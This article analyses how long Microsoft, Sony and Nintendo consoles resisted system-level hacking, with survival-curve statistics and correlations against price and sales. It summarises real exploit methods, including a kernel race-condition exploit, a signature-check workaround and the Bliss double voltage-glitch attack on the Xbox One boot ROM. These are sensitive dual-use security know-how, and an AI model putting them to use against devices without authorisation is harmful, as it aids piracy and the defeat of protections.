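| March 2026 | Demonstration of Bliss, an attack on the boot ROM | 148 |

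The 2017 attack used two known flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser. Xbox One Research gives two reasons why they led to nothing further. Edge ran in a sandbox, which limited what it could reach. Edge also worked only while the console had a valid connection to Xbox Live, which required the newest software. Attackers therefore could not keep an old version and experiment in private, as PlayStation owners often did. Every attempt took place online, where Microsoft might notice it.

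In June 2017 a hacker published a flaw in the Xbox One's file browser that let owners access parts of the storage Microsoft had meant to block. They could extract their saved games, edit them and put them back. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May.

The administrator accounts of 2018 and later gave owners high privileges on retail consoles, but only in developer mode, so they do not count as system-level breaks. Attacks on the special units that console makers produce for game developers do not count either.

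A method that Xbox One Research released in September 2019 is harder to classify. It loads a custom version of the program that starts a guest operating system, but ConsoleMods Wiki does not report that it let anyone run unsigned code outside developer mode. If the method did allow that, the system-level figure would fall to 70 months.

### The 2024 attack on SystemOS

The attack that worked on a console in its normal mode began with Game Script, an app from Microsoft's store that let people write small programs in a special language. The language also let them read and change the app's memory directly, which an attacker could use to run any code inside the app, according to Xbox One Research's *Code Execution via Game Script UWP App*. The hacker Emma Kirkpatrick published this first half of the attack on 8 June 2024.

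The second half was a flaw in the Windows kernel, which SystemOS shared with ordinary PCs. The Xbox had inherited the flaw from Microsoft's PC software, much as the Switch had inherited one from Nvidia's chip. The kernel checked a piece of data and used it a moment later, so a program could change the data in between and make the kernel act on unchecked data. GCVE (2024), a database of security flaws, published its entry on 11 June and lists affected versions of Windows 10 going back to the first.

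Kirkpatrick announced the full attack a day before that entry appeared, and released it with Lander Brandt on 15 July as Collateral Damage. The exploit sometimes lost its race with the kernel. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that the console then crashed and restarted, with little danger of permanent damage.

The attack gave complete control of SystemOS on both the Xbox One and the Xbox Series, without developer mode. It did not reach HostOS or the hypervisor. Kirkpatrick told owners, in posts collected by the security newsletter the grugq (2024), that this was not a jailbreak and would not allow piracy.

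Signature checks still restricted what the hackers could run after they took control of the SystemOS kernel. They wanted to use PowerShell, Microsoft's tool for controlling Windows with typed commands. Its main program was signed by Microsoft and started normally, but some of the libraries it needed came from other companies and would not load. The hackers got around this with another Microsoft-signed tool, which turns source code into a running program. They gave it the source code for a loader that did not check signatures, and used that loader to start PowerShell. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes this workaround, along with a program that let users connect to the console from another computer.

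The Xbox Series was slightly less open than the Xbox One. Xbox One owners could install unofficial apps after changing a few settings. On the Xbox Series, the apps appeared in the menu but would not start. Xbox One Research suspected that the newer console no longer accepted a test key that the hobbyists had used to encrypt the apps.

Microsoft had fixed the kernel flaw on the console by 13 August, 29 days after the release of Collateral Damage. The update it released that day was newer than the first version that resisted the attack. Microsoft also removed Game Script from the store and put it on a blocklist.

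### Does control of SystemOS count?

Brandt wrote in crtasm's thread that he and Kirkpatrick would probably not call Collateral Damage a proper hack of the console, because it left HostOS untouched. By that standard, the Xbox One lasted 148 months and the Xbox Series is still unbroken.

Collateral Damage ran unsigned code with full control of an operating system, on retail consoles in their normal mode. That is a system-level break by the definition used for other consoles, so the figures are 128 months for the Xbox One and 44 for the Xbox Series. A stricter standard would also have to apply to the other consoles. The PlayStation 5's figure of 23 months is based on an attack that controlled the kernel but not the hypervisor beneath it, and that could not play copied games. The Switch 2's figure of 16 months is based on an attack that never reached the kernel.

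The choice of standard affects the Xbox Series figure more than the Xbox One figure. Using the stricter standard instead of the looser one lengthens the Xbox One's time to first break by 20 months, or about a sixth. The Xbox Series was broken in less than four years under the looser standard, but has not been broken under the stricter one.

### Reading games without being able to play copies

At about the same time, other hobbyists used *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* to get into the virtual machine that runs games. An altered save file for the game could run an attacker's script. This was much like the saved-game attacks of 2003, except that the script could not leave the virtual machine.

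The hobbyists surprised even Brandt by making the console attach a second game to the virtual machine that was already running Vermintide 2, then copying out the second game's files in decrypted form. After an update, those files no longer appeared. Xbox One Research guessed that HostOS now allowed only one game at a time, so the hobbyists disconnected Vermintide 2 while it was still running, and the console then accepted another game in its place.

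The hobbyists could read a game's files on a computer, but this was not a copied-game break, because a console still would not run an altered or unlicensed copy. The virtual machines kept the attackers away from HostOS but did not protect the game files, because the games system needed them in decrypted form and any program inside it could request them.

### Bliss: two glitches in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen presented the attack on the boot ROM at the RE//verse conference in March 2026 and named it Bliss. TechSpot called it the first public and reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

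The fullest written account is The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*. The article exaggerates the console's record by claiming that every software attack had failed, but its description of the method matches Semiconductor Engineering's, which includes slides from the talk.

Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and had never tried fault injection. He did not expect to find a programming mistake. Somebody had already recovered the ROM's contents by examining the chip under an electron microscope, according to a commenter in crtasm's thread, and the code had no known bugs. The remaining option was to glitch the chip through its power supply.

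Timing was the first obstacle. The Xbox 360 sent diagnostic codes that attackers could use to track its start-up. The Xbox One's ROM could send such codes too, but Microsoft had turned them off by burning fuses. The ROM also had random pauses at 37 points, which made up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions it ran.

Gaasedelen's first useful glitch made the processor skip the test that kept the diagnostic codes turned off. With the codes back on, he could follow the start-up as it happened. He also built instruments that detected faint electrical signs of the chip's activity, and he used those signs to time his later glitches.

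He then attacked the step in which the ROM copies part of the next bootloader out of flash storage. An owner can rewrite that storage, so Gaasedelen could choose the data the processor was copying. A well-timed glitch made the processor use some of that data as the address of its next instruction, so it jumped to a location he had chosen.

This was only about half the work, though on many chips it would have been enough. Microsoft had divided the ROM's memory into 12 regions and restricted each part of the start-up to the regions it needed. Gaasedelen's code ran inside the part that reads flash storage and could access almost nothing else. To remove this restriction, he needed another glitch earlier in the same start-up to make the processor skip the instruction that turned it on.

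This first glitch changed the conditions for the second, so Gaasedelen had to find the second one again. The search took millions of automatic restarts and wore out several flash chips. He also used AI tools to write emulators of the ROM and the hardware around it, so he could rehearse attacks without much test equipment.

### What the attack revealed about the defences

Each glitch works about once in a hundred tries. If the two are independent, the chance that both work in one start-up is

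0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. Confining the start-up code therefore made success about a hundred times rarer than it would have been with a single glitch. That is a large improvement, but a machine can restart a console all day. The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack succeeds within one to thirty minutes and thinks that refinement could bring the wait down to seconds.

The ROM also had 13 checkpoints, which kept a running hash of the steps completed and reset the console if a step was missing. They did not catch this pair of glitches.

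The disappearing keys did not help either, because Bliss takes effect before any of them disappear. Gaasedelen could make the chip's encryption hardware decrypt whatever he gave it. In a live demonstration, he read out the console's fuses and decrypted the later start-up programs. Schneier noted that an attacker with this access can also decrypt games.

The break may have become public before March 2026. A ConsoleMods Wiki entry dated 12 May credits Gaasedelen with running code in the boot ROM and links to a Twitter thread. The entry gives no year, but he started in early 2024 and gave his talk in March 2026, so it must be 2024 or 2025, which is 126 or 138 months after launch. However, he had code running in the ROM well before he could escape its confinement, and the entry may refer to that stage, so March 2026 is the safer date for a complete break.

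Gaasedelen took about two years to find Bliss, but repeating the attack takes much less time. It involves adding a cheap microcontroller, soldering a few wires and removing some components from the circuit board. Someone with basic soldering skills could probably do this for far less than $600, so the 2013 console no longer meets Microsoft's target.

The attack did Microsoft little harm by then. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, according to a commenter in crtasm's thread. An owner who wants to cheat or play copies online would also have to evade detection by Xbox Live, and another commenter pointed out that Microsoft's servers can still identify a console as a 2013 model. Gaasedelen said he had no interest in piracy and presented the attack as a way to preserve games and repair old machines. For example, Microsoft had paired each disc drive with its circuit board, so an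 owner could not simply replace a broken drive. Nobody is known to have used Bliss to play a copied game, and doing so would require much more software.

### Which consoles are still closed

KitGuru reported that Gaasedelen limited his claim to the 2013 model, which could mean every Xbox One of the original design or only the early ones. According to The CyberSec Guru, Microsoft had switched on on-chip monitors that detect sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014. A Hacker News commenter also understood the attack to work only on early consoles in which this protection was off. If so, some consoles that look identical to the vulnerable ones are probably safe.

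The later Xbox One S and Xbox One X also have the monitors. Weston's slides listed glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X in 2018, eight years before the glitch attack became public. The newer chips also use a separate processor to reset the console. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker might glitch the check that determines whether the monitors are on, but he has not tried this and has no plans to attack the newer models.

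| Model | Public attack on SystemOS | Public attack on the boot ROM |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, 2013 model | July 2024, fixed by August | March 2026, cannot be fixed |
| Xbox One S and Xbox One X | July 2024, fixed by August | None known |
| Xbox Series X and S | July 2024, fixed by August | None known |

The latest of these accounts date from spring 2026. If no break has followed, the Xbox Series has gone 73 months, to December 2026, without a public attack on its HostOS, hypervisor or boot ROM. Owners of a Series console or a later Xbox One can use Collateral Damage only if they have not updated the console since summer 2024 and have a copy of an app that Microsoft no longer offers.

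## The whole record in one table and one curve

Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo have launched eleven home consoles since November 2001. Hackers have broken all of them, by the definition of a system-level break used so far. The table gives the number of calendar months from each console's first sale to its first break.

| Console | First sale | Copied games | System level | Boot level | Status in December 2026 |
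|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | 6 | 6 | At most 7 | Open to modchips |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | 4 | 13 | 69? | Open, permanently on older boards |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | Not known | 13? | At most 25? | Open |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | 45 | 38? | Not known | Open; outsiders can calculate signing keys |
| Wii U | Nov 2012 | 6? | 13 | Not known | Open |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Not known | 25 | Not known | Open up to version 12.02 |
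| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | None known | 128? | 148 | 2013 model permanently open |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Not known | At most 11 | 13 | Early consoles permanently open |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | At most 70 | 23? | None known | Closed on the newest software |
| Xbox Series | Nov 2020 | None known | 44? | None known | Closed on the newest software |
| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | None known | 16? | None known | Closed on the newest software |

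A question mark means another reasonable reading would change the figure by at least six months or remove it. For example, the boot-level figures for the Xbox 360 and the Wii come from attacks on start-up code that updates could not readily repair, rather than on the boot ROM.

The conference schedule supports 13 months for the Wii rather than the one month in older tallies. It dates Steil and Domke's (2007) talk, *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, to 28 December 2007, and according to *Playstation 3 Hacking*, bushing appeared at the end of that talk to explain how his group had broken the Wii. For the PlayStation 3, GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* counted 45 months, to the USB device of summer 2010 rather than to Hotz's attack. The headline of Harper's Switch 2 report describes October's attack as the first without a modchip, which implies an earlier attack with one,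 but there is no dated demonstration to put in the table.

### Averages and unbroken consoles

The eleven system-level times add up to 330 months, so the mean is 30 months. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is 16 months. Most of the difference comes from the Xbox One, without which the mean drops to 20 months. The median is therefore a better guide to a typical console, and it is the Switch 2's time. *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026) is wrong in its headline, since five consoles were broken sooner.

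Four of the disputed system-level times depend on how much control attackers must gain for a break to count. The table uses the main count. The strict count, used below, includes a break only when attackers control the most privileged software on the main processor, which is the hypervisor on consoles that have one and the kernel on the rest. Under the strict count, the PlayStation 5 lasted 47 months instead of 23, the Xbox One lasted 148 instead of 128, and nobody has publicly broken the Xbox Series in 73 months or the Switch 2 in 18. The other seven times stay the same.

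In the strict count, the Xbox Series and the Switch 2 are censored observations, meaning that they are still unbroken and we know only the minimum time their security will last. Averaging only the other nine consoles would make console security look weaker than it is, because the average would include recent consoles that were broken quickly but leave out those that are still unbroken.

This happened with the PlayStation 3, whose time to hack was "not yet" in the 2007 version of Steil's table. By the dates used here, hackers had broken three of the consoles in the table above by the end of 2007, after an average of 11 months. The PlayStation 3 lasted 38 months, which raised the average for all four to 17.5 months.

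Treating unbroken consoles as if they broke today is also wrong, because their real times to first break can only be longer. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) states that censored times underestimate the true ones. The paper is about cancer patients, many of whom are still alive when a study ends, but the same problem applies to consoles.

### Building the survival curve

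Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual solution in 1958. Applied here, their method estimates the share of consoles still unbroken at each age. It uses only the first break of each console, so later attacks on the Xbox 360 are not counted. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the method by hand on ten imaginary hospital patients, about as many as there are consoles.

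For each age at which at least one console breaks, let n be the number of consoles still unbroken and under observation just before, and d the number that break. The share that get through is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share S(t) still unbroken after t months:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ),

where k is the number of separate break ages up to t. An unbroken console counts towards n for as long as it has been on sale, then drops out without counting as a break.

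| Month | Main count: breaks | Main count: share unbroken | Strict count: breaks | Strict count: share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| 6 | 1 of 11 | 91% | 1 of 11 | 91% |
| 11 | 1 of 10 | 82% | 1 of 10 | 82% |
| 13 | 3 of 9 | 55% | 3 of 9 | 55% |
| 16 | 1 of 6 | 45% | – | 55% |
| 18 | – | 45% | Switch 2 drops out | 55% |
| 23 | 1 of 5 | 36% | – | 55% |
| 25 | 1 of 4 | 27% | 1 of 5 | 44% |
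| 38 | 1 of 3 | 18% | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| 44 | 1 of 2 | 9% | – | 33% |
| 47 | – | 9% | 1 of 3 | 22% |
| 73 | – | 9% | Xbox Series drops out | 22% |
| 128 | 1 of 1 | 0% | – | 22% |
| 148 | – | 0% | 1 of 1 | 0% |

On a graph, each column of shares steps down at every break. In the strict count, six consoles were unbroken after month 13, but the Switch 2 has been on sale for only 18 months, so only five remain in the count at month 25. The PlayStation 4 was broken that month, leaving four of the five unbroken, so the share falls from 55% to four-fifths of that, or 44%.

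The median is the first month when the curve is at or below 50%, which is month 16 in the main count and month 25 in the strict count. Leaving out the two unbroken consoles would wrongly lower the strict median to 13 months. No console is censored in the main count, so its curve is the fraction of consoles still unbroken.

The last step of the strict curve means little. The curve falls to zero because the Xbox One was the only console still under observation when it broke at 148 months, but the Xbox Series may well last longer than that.

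### How uncertain the curve is

Greenwood's formula, which D'Arrigo and colleagues also give, estimates the variance of each point on the curve:

Var S(t) = S(t)² × Σ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)),

where the sum covers every break age up to t. The square root is the standard error, and going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval. In the main count, 36% of consoles were unbroken after 24 months, with an interval from 8% to 65%. The strict count gives 55%, with an interval from 25% to 84%. After 48 months, the strict figure is 22% and its interval runs from −4% to 48%. A negative share is impossible, and it appears because the calculation works properly only for much larger samples.

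The true value of the main median very probably lies between 11 and 44 months, the second-shortest and second-longest of the eleven times. Each console has an even chance of being broken before or after the true median, so it would be very unusual for fewer than two to fall on one side of it. Adding a single console can also change the estimate. Nintendo's GameCube went on sale two months before the Xbox, and including it with Steil's time of 12 months would cut the median from 16 to 13.

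Even these wide ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume that consoles break independently of each other. One attack broke the Xbox One and the Xbox Series on the same day, and what hackers had learned from the Switch helped them attack the Switch 2. The yearly congress also helps explain why three consoles have the same figure of 13 months.

The method also assumes that consoles launched early and late are equally likely to reach a given age unbroken. This matters most in the strict count, because both unbroken consoles are recent and the curve estimates their future from how older consoles fared.

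### Breaks per month

A simpler measure divides the number of breaks by the total months that consoles spent unbroken. The main count gives 11/330, or 3.3 breaks per 100 console-months, and the strict count gives 9/405, or 2.2. This measure also uses censored observations, because an unbroken console adds its months to the total without adding a break.

If the break rate r were the same at every age, the share unbroken after t months would be

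S(t) = e^(−rt).

At the main count's rate, that formula predicts 67% of consoles would still be unbroken after one year and 2% after ten. The actual shares were 82% and 9%. Splitting the main count by age shows where the difference comes from.

| Age of console | Breaks | Console-months at risk | Breaks per 100 console-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 125 | 1.6 |
| Second year | 5 | 66 | 7.6 |
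| Third and fourth years | 3 | 59 | 5.1 |
| After four years | 1 | 80 | 1.3 |

The rate rises and then falls. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues give tuberculosis patients as an example of this pattern, and healthy people as an example of constant risk.

One would expect the rate of breaks to rise while attackers are learning how a console works and flaws in software it shares with other machines are becoming known, then fall once attackers move on to a newer console. These effects can cancel out, so a steady overall rate would not prove that a console's risk stayed constant. An old console does not necessarily get safer, because its attackers can improve. Miceli failed to break the Xbox 360's hypervisor, worked as a professional security engineer for seven years, and then succeeded when the console was two decades old.

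In the main count, only the Xbox One was still unbroken after four years, so the low break rate from then on describes that console and not old consoles in general. The overall rate would fall even if each console had its own constant rate, because consoles with higher rates tend to break first. Eleven consoles are too few to separate that effect from a real loss of interest among attackers.

### Other ways of counting

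The next table repeats the calculations with different rules. The second row excludes the 2024 attack on the Xbox's app system and dates the Xbox One's break to 2026. That attack was the only one on the Xbox Series, so that console then counts as unbroken. The last two rows treat hardware revisions as separate consoles.

| Count | Entries | Broken | Median | Unbroken after 24 months | Unbroken after 48 months | Breaks per 100 console-months |
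|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, Xbox One broken in 2024 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 36% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Main, Xbox One broken in 2026 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 36% | 18% | 2.6 |
| Strict | 11 | 9 | 25 | 55% | 22% | 2.2 |
| Main, with revisions | 16 | 16 | 14 | 38% | 19% | About 3.0 |
| Strict, with revisions | 15 | 11 | 25 | 53% | 30% | About 1.7 |

The added entries are the revised Xbox of 2002 (2 months), the slim PlayStation 3 (11 months), the slim Xbox 360 (14 months), the Xbox One S of 2016 and the Xbox One X of 2017. The 2024 attack broke the last two after more than six years, but they remain unbroken in the strict count. The slim PlayStation 3 is missing from the strict count because neither Hotz's attack nor the USB device took control of its hypervisor.

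Both counts exclude later Wiis, because known flaws left them open to attack from the day they went on sale. They also exclude Switches with the corrected chip, because there is no firm date for their first break.

Whether the Xbox One was first broken in 2024 or 2026 makes little difference to the summary figures. It lasted longest either way, so the median stays at 16 months, and if only its date changes, the mean rises from 30 months to 32. Ignoring the 2024 attack for the Xbox Series matters more, because it doubles the share of consoles that lasted four years.

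In the main count, hackers broke most consoles less than two years after launch, but in the strict count slightly more than half lasted longer than that. In all five counts, hackers had broken at least half by month 25. The share that lasted four years is much less certain, ranging from 9% to 30%.

### Generations and makers

In 2007 Steil thought devices were being broken faster than before, probably because more people had become interested in hacking. Consoles launched since then do not support this view, and they only weakly support the opposite one. The table shows the main count, with the strict figure in brackets where it differs.

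| Launched | Microsoft | Sony | Nintendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6 | – | – |
| 2005–2006 | 13 | 38 | 13 |
| 2012–2013 | 128 (148) | 25 | 13 |
| 2017 | – | – | 11 |
| 2020–2025 | 44 (73+) | 23 (47) | 16 (18+) |

The median time to first break rises from 13 months for the consoles of 2005 and 2006 to 19 for those of 2012 to 2017 and 23 for the latest three. But only Microsoft's consoles show a large improvement. Nintendo's have all lasted between 11 and 16 months. Sony's times get shorter in the main count, and in the strict count the PlayStation 5 lasted only nine months longer than the PlayStation 3.

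The same attack broke the Xbox One and the Xbox Series on the same day. Microsoft's drop from 128 months to 44 therefore comes from the 84 months between their launches, and it doesn't show that the Xbox Series was easier to break.

The logrank test, the standard way to compare survival curves, can check whether newer consoles as a group have lasted longer. For each group, it compares the number of breaks O with the number E that one would expect if both groups had the same chance of breaking at every age:

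χ² = (O₁ − E₁)²/E₁ + (O₂ − E₂)²/E₂.

Hackers broke all four consoles launched before 2010, against an expected 2.6, and all seven launched later, against an expected 8.4. That gives χ² ≈ 1.0, and the strict count gives about 2.2. Neither reaches 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. With so few consoles, the test could detect only a very large improvement, so it does not rule out a smaller one. But the claim that console security in general now lasts longer rests almost entirely on Microsoft's consoles.

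### A comparison with ordinary software

The closest large study covers ordinary software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) collected 700 released versions of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. For each version, they measured the "honeymoon", the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw. It ranged from one day to more than three years, with a median of 110 days.

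The console median of 16 months is more than four times the study's median of 110 days, but the two figures measure different things. A single exploitable flaw ended a program's honeymoon, whereas breaking a console's whole system often takes several flaws used in sequence. An attack confined to one program is a fairer comparison, and the Switch 2 had one a day after launch. The study also timed each version separately, while the main count times each console only once, through years of updates. The 110-day median may also be too short, because a plain median leaves out versions with no reported flaw by the end of the study.

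Clark and colleagues mainly compared the honeymoon with the wait for the second flaw. If flaws turned up at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second half the time, and the median ratio of first to second would be 1. Instead, the first was longer for 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%, and the median ratio was 1.54. They concluded that at first, attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than its quality. Once attackers have learned enough to find one flaw, they usually find the next sooner, even though the easiest should already be gone.

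About 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, which supports this explanation because people had overlooked those flaws for at least one whole release. The first flaw also tended to be found relatively sooner when it was in old code than when it was in new code. Consoles have similar cases. For example, *Nintendo Doubles Down on Switch 2 Security* (De Meo, 2026) reports that the limited attack of July 2026 worked on every version of the Switch 2's system software.

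The size of the effect depends on what counts as a honeymoon. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. When Clark and colleagues allowed for these, the median honeymoon fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, the value a constant rate would give.

Clark, Blaze and Smith looked for the same pattern in cryptography and virtual machines in *Blood in the Water*. Attacks on one well-known key-exchange protocol came in quick succession after a long quiet period, and in two VMware products the first flaw took longer to find than the second. The researchers called this a cursory first look, and their examples are too few to establish a general rule.

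Only five of the eleven consoles have clear dates for both a first system-level break and a separate later one.

| Console | Months to first break | Months from first to next |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | 13 | 32 |
| PlayStation 3 | 38 | 7 |
| PlayStation 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Xbox One | 128 | 20 |
| PlayStation 5 | 23 | 24 |

Three of the five had a honeymoon in this sense, close to the study's 62%, but chance could easily produce that result with only five cases. The PlayStation 5 fell a month short of having one. The Xbox 360 is the clear exception, because Microsoft had fixed the hypervisor flaw and attackers needed more than two years to find a way to exploit it again.

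## Which factors go with a longer life

Only Microsoft's consoles have clearly become harder to break. Microsoft may have built them better, or fewer capable people may have attacked them. The relevant factors are the console's price, the number of people attacking it, the number of barriers in its design, and its resistance to fault injection. The figures in months below come from the main count unless labeled strict.

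### Price and sales

A high price could delay the first break because attackers often destroy consoles during their research and have to replace them. High sales could lead to an earlier break, since a console with more owners probably has more attackers.

Digital Trends' *The launch price of every major game console* covers American home consoles up to the Switch. Morris (2025), in *Nintendo’s Switch 2 will be available on June 5*, gives $450 for the Switch 2, half as much again as the first Switch. Inflation makes a large difference over this period. The original Xbox and the Switch both cost $300, but the Xbox's $300 was worth far more. Video Game Console Library's *Console Launch Prices Compared* (2026) converts prices to 2026 dollars. The table below uses the US consumer price index to convert them to dollars of June 2025, when the Switch 2 went on sale. For the original Xbox, that gives

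$300 × 322.6 / 177.4 = $545.

The sales figures for the PlayStation 3 and PlayStation 4 come from Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Business Data & Sales*, and those for the PlayStation 5 come from Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 100 million* (2026). The figures for the Switch and Switch 2 come from Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million* (2026). Microsoft stopped publishing unit sales during the Xbox One's life, so the figures for its last two consoles are rough estimates from outside the company.

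| Console | Launch price | In 2025 dollars | Units sold (millions) | Months to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | $300 | $545 | 24 | 6 |
| Xbox 360 | $300–400 | $490–653 | 84 | 13 |
| Wii | $250 | $400 | 102 | 13 |
| PlayStation 3 | $500–600 | $800–960 | 87 | 38 |
| Wii U | $300–350 | $420–490 | 14 | 13 |
| PlayStation 4 | $400 | $554 | 117 | 25 |
| Xbox One | $500 | $692 | About 58 | 128 |
| Switch | $300 | $397 | 157 | 11 |
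| PlayStation 5 | $400–500 | $496–620 | 100 | 23 |
| Xbox Series | $300–500 | $372–620 | About 30 | 44 |
| Switch 2 | $450 | $450 | 26 | 16 |

A rank correlation measures whether two lists put the consoles in the same order. It ignores the size of the gaps, so the Xbox One's 128 months count only as the longest time. For each console, let d be the difference between its two ranks. With n consoles, Spearman's coefficient is

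ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The next table ranks all values from lowest to highest and uses the most expensive model of each console. Tied consoles each get the average of their ranks.

| Console | Rank by months | Rank by price | d² | Rank by sales | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
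| Xbox | 1 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Xbox 360 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| Wii | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| PlayStation 3 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Wii U | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| PlayStation 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Xbox One | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Switch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 81 |
| PlayStation 5 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 1 |
| Xbox Series | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 4 | 36 |
| Switch 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | 70.5 | | 210 |

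With eleven consoles, n(n² − 1) is 1,320, so

ρ(price) = 1 − 6 × 70.5 / 1,320 = 0.68

ρ(sales) = 1 − 6 × 210 / 1,320 = 0.05.

The ties change these figures by less than 0.01. If two lists are unrelated, ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.32 here. A result must therefore be above about 0.62 or below about −0.62 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

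Price passes that test, but sales fall far short. The price result depends on which model of each console is used. With the cheapest models, Σd² rises to 142 and ρ falls to 0.35. The $300 Xbox Series S causes nearly all of that drop, because it was the cheapest of the eleven machines when adjusted for inflation and lasted longer than all but one. Without the Xbox Series, which fell to the same attack as the Xbox One, ρ is 0.68 for the most expensive models and 0.70 for the cheapest.

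The strict count gives only a range for the correlation between price and how long security lasted, because nobody knows when the security of the Xbox Series and the Switch 2 will be broken. If each console's price is that of its most expensive model, ρ could be between 0.39 and 0.66.

### Why price is probably not the cause

Buying consoles costs an attacker much less than the work does. According to *The Xbox One's 13-year security run ends in a shower of sparks* (2026), Gaasedelen spent three years on the boot ROM attack and destroyed dozens of consoles. No other account confirms this, and The CyberSec Guru's starting date of early 2024 implies about two years. Even at the launch price, three dozen consoles would have cost $18,000, and second-hand ones were much cheaper by then, while two years of a skilled engineer's time is worth many times as much.

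Price also largely separates Nintendo from its rivals. Nintendo's four consoles are the cheapest in the ranking above, and all were broken within 16 months of launch. Among the seven Sony and Microsoft consoles, the correlation between price and time to first break (ρ = 0.56) is below the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance in a sample that small. A higher price alone would not have fixed the flaw in the Switch's boot ROM, but the Sony and Microsoft consoles were also more powerful, and most had more layers of protection.

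### How many attackers, and what they stood to gain

Total sales are a poor measure of how many people attacked a console before its first break. Most of the Switch's 157 million buyers bought it after hackers had broken its security. First-year sales would be better, but they would still count owners, very few of whom could find a break.

The teams that broke these consoles were tiny. Huang, Hotz and Gaasedelen did most of their work alone, Kirkpatrick and Brandt released the 2024 Xbox attack as a pair, and bushing and colleagues put four names on their PlayStation 3 talk. If one owner in ten million had the skill and interest to break a console, the 73 million Wiis sold by late 2010 would have produced about seven such people, and the Wii U's 14 million one or two. But the people who had broken the Wii moved on to the Wii U, so what one expert chooses to work on can matter more than fifty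 million extra buyers.

Potential revenue from piracy does not explain the order well either. Chips that let a console play copied games have typically cost around $50, and the Xtender for the original Xbox cost $79. If, for illustration, 1% of the Xbox's 24 million owners had bought a chip at $79, the makers would have taken in about $19 million. Piracy could therefore pay for serious research even on a console with modest sales. The Xbox One offered the same potential revenue, having sold more than twice as many units, but no such product appeared.

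Rewards for reporting flaws came too late to explain much about how long consoles lasted. According to Microsoft's *Xbox* page of security announcements, the company's programme began in January 2020, when the Xbox One was already 74 months old. It offered up to $20,000 for flaws in the Xbox network and services. Even if a boot ROM flaw had qualified, the top reward would have paid Gaasedelen about $10,000 for each year of work. A reward can also make a console appear to last longer without making it any safer, because a finder who takes the money reports the flaw privately.

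Legal threats seem to have delayed publication more than research. Huang waited about three months to publish the Xbox key, partly because of MIT's legal concerns. In *Console Hacking 2016*, marcan (2016) mentioned "unfounded legal challenges" over the PlayStation 3, but by then marcan had gone on to help break the Wii U and was presenting work on the PlayStation 4. However, the record covers only people who carried on, not those the law frightened off, so its full effect could be larger.

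### A rule for counting barriers

In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil saw a link between a device's security and how long it lasted. The evidence comes mainly from the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3, which have by far the most security features listed in the table there. The other devices have at most two listed features each, and their known times range from two weeks to a year.

Another weakness of counting features is that some don't delay the first break. The 14 on bushing and colleagues' checklist include fuses against downgrades, which protect a console only after a break. Attackers may also have no need to defeat a feature. In the slides for *Console Hacking 2016*, marcan42 (2016) lists a security processor on the PlayStation 4 and adds that "you can just ignore" it.

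A better count includes only the barriers between a game and full control of the main processor. A console gets one point if its launch design denied games kernel privileges, and another if a hypervisor ran beneath the kernel. Each barrier earns its point no matter how long it lasted. The count leaves out security processors because the protection they provide varies widely between consoles.

The table also records two factors that the following sections use. A console counts as built to resist fault injection if its maker, or someone who has studied its start-up code, describes specific measures against such attacks. Encrypted memory does not count because its main purpose is to stop people from reading or altering data.

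| Console | Games kept out of the kernel | Hypervisor | Barriers | Built to resist fault injection | Owners could run their own software | Months to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | No | No | 0 | No | No | 6 |
| Xbox 360 | No | Yes | 1 | No | Not at launch | 13 |
| Wii | No | No | 0 | No | No | 13 |
| PlayStation 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 | No | Yes, until 2009–10 | 38 |
| Wii U | Yes | No | 1 | No | No | 13 |
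| PlayStation 4 | Yes | No | 1 | No | No | 25 |
| Xbox One | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes | From 2016 | 128 |
| Switch | Yes | No | 1 | No | No | 11 |
| PlayStation 5 | Yes | Yes | 2 | None documented | No | 23 |
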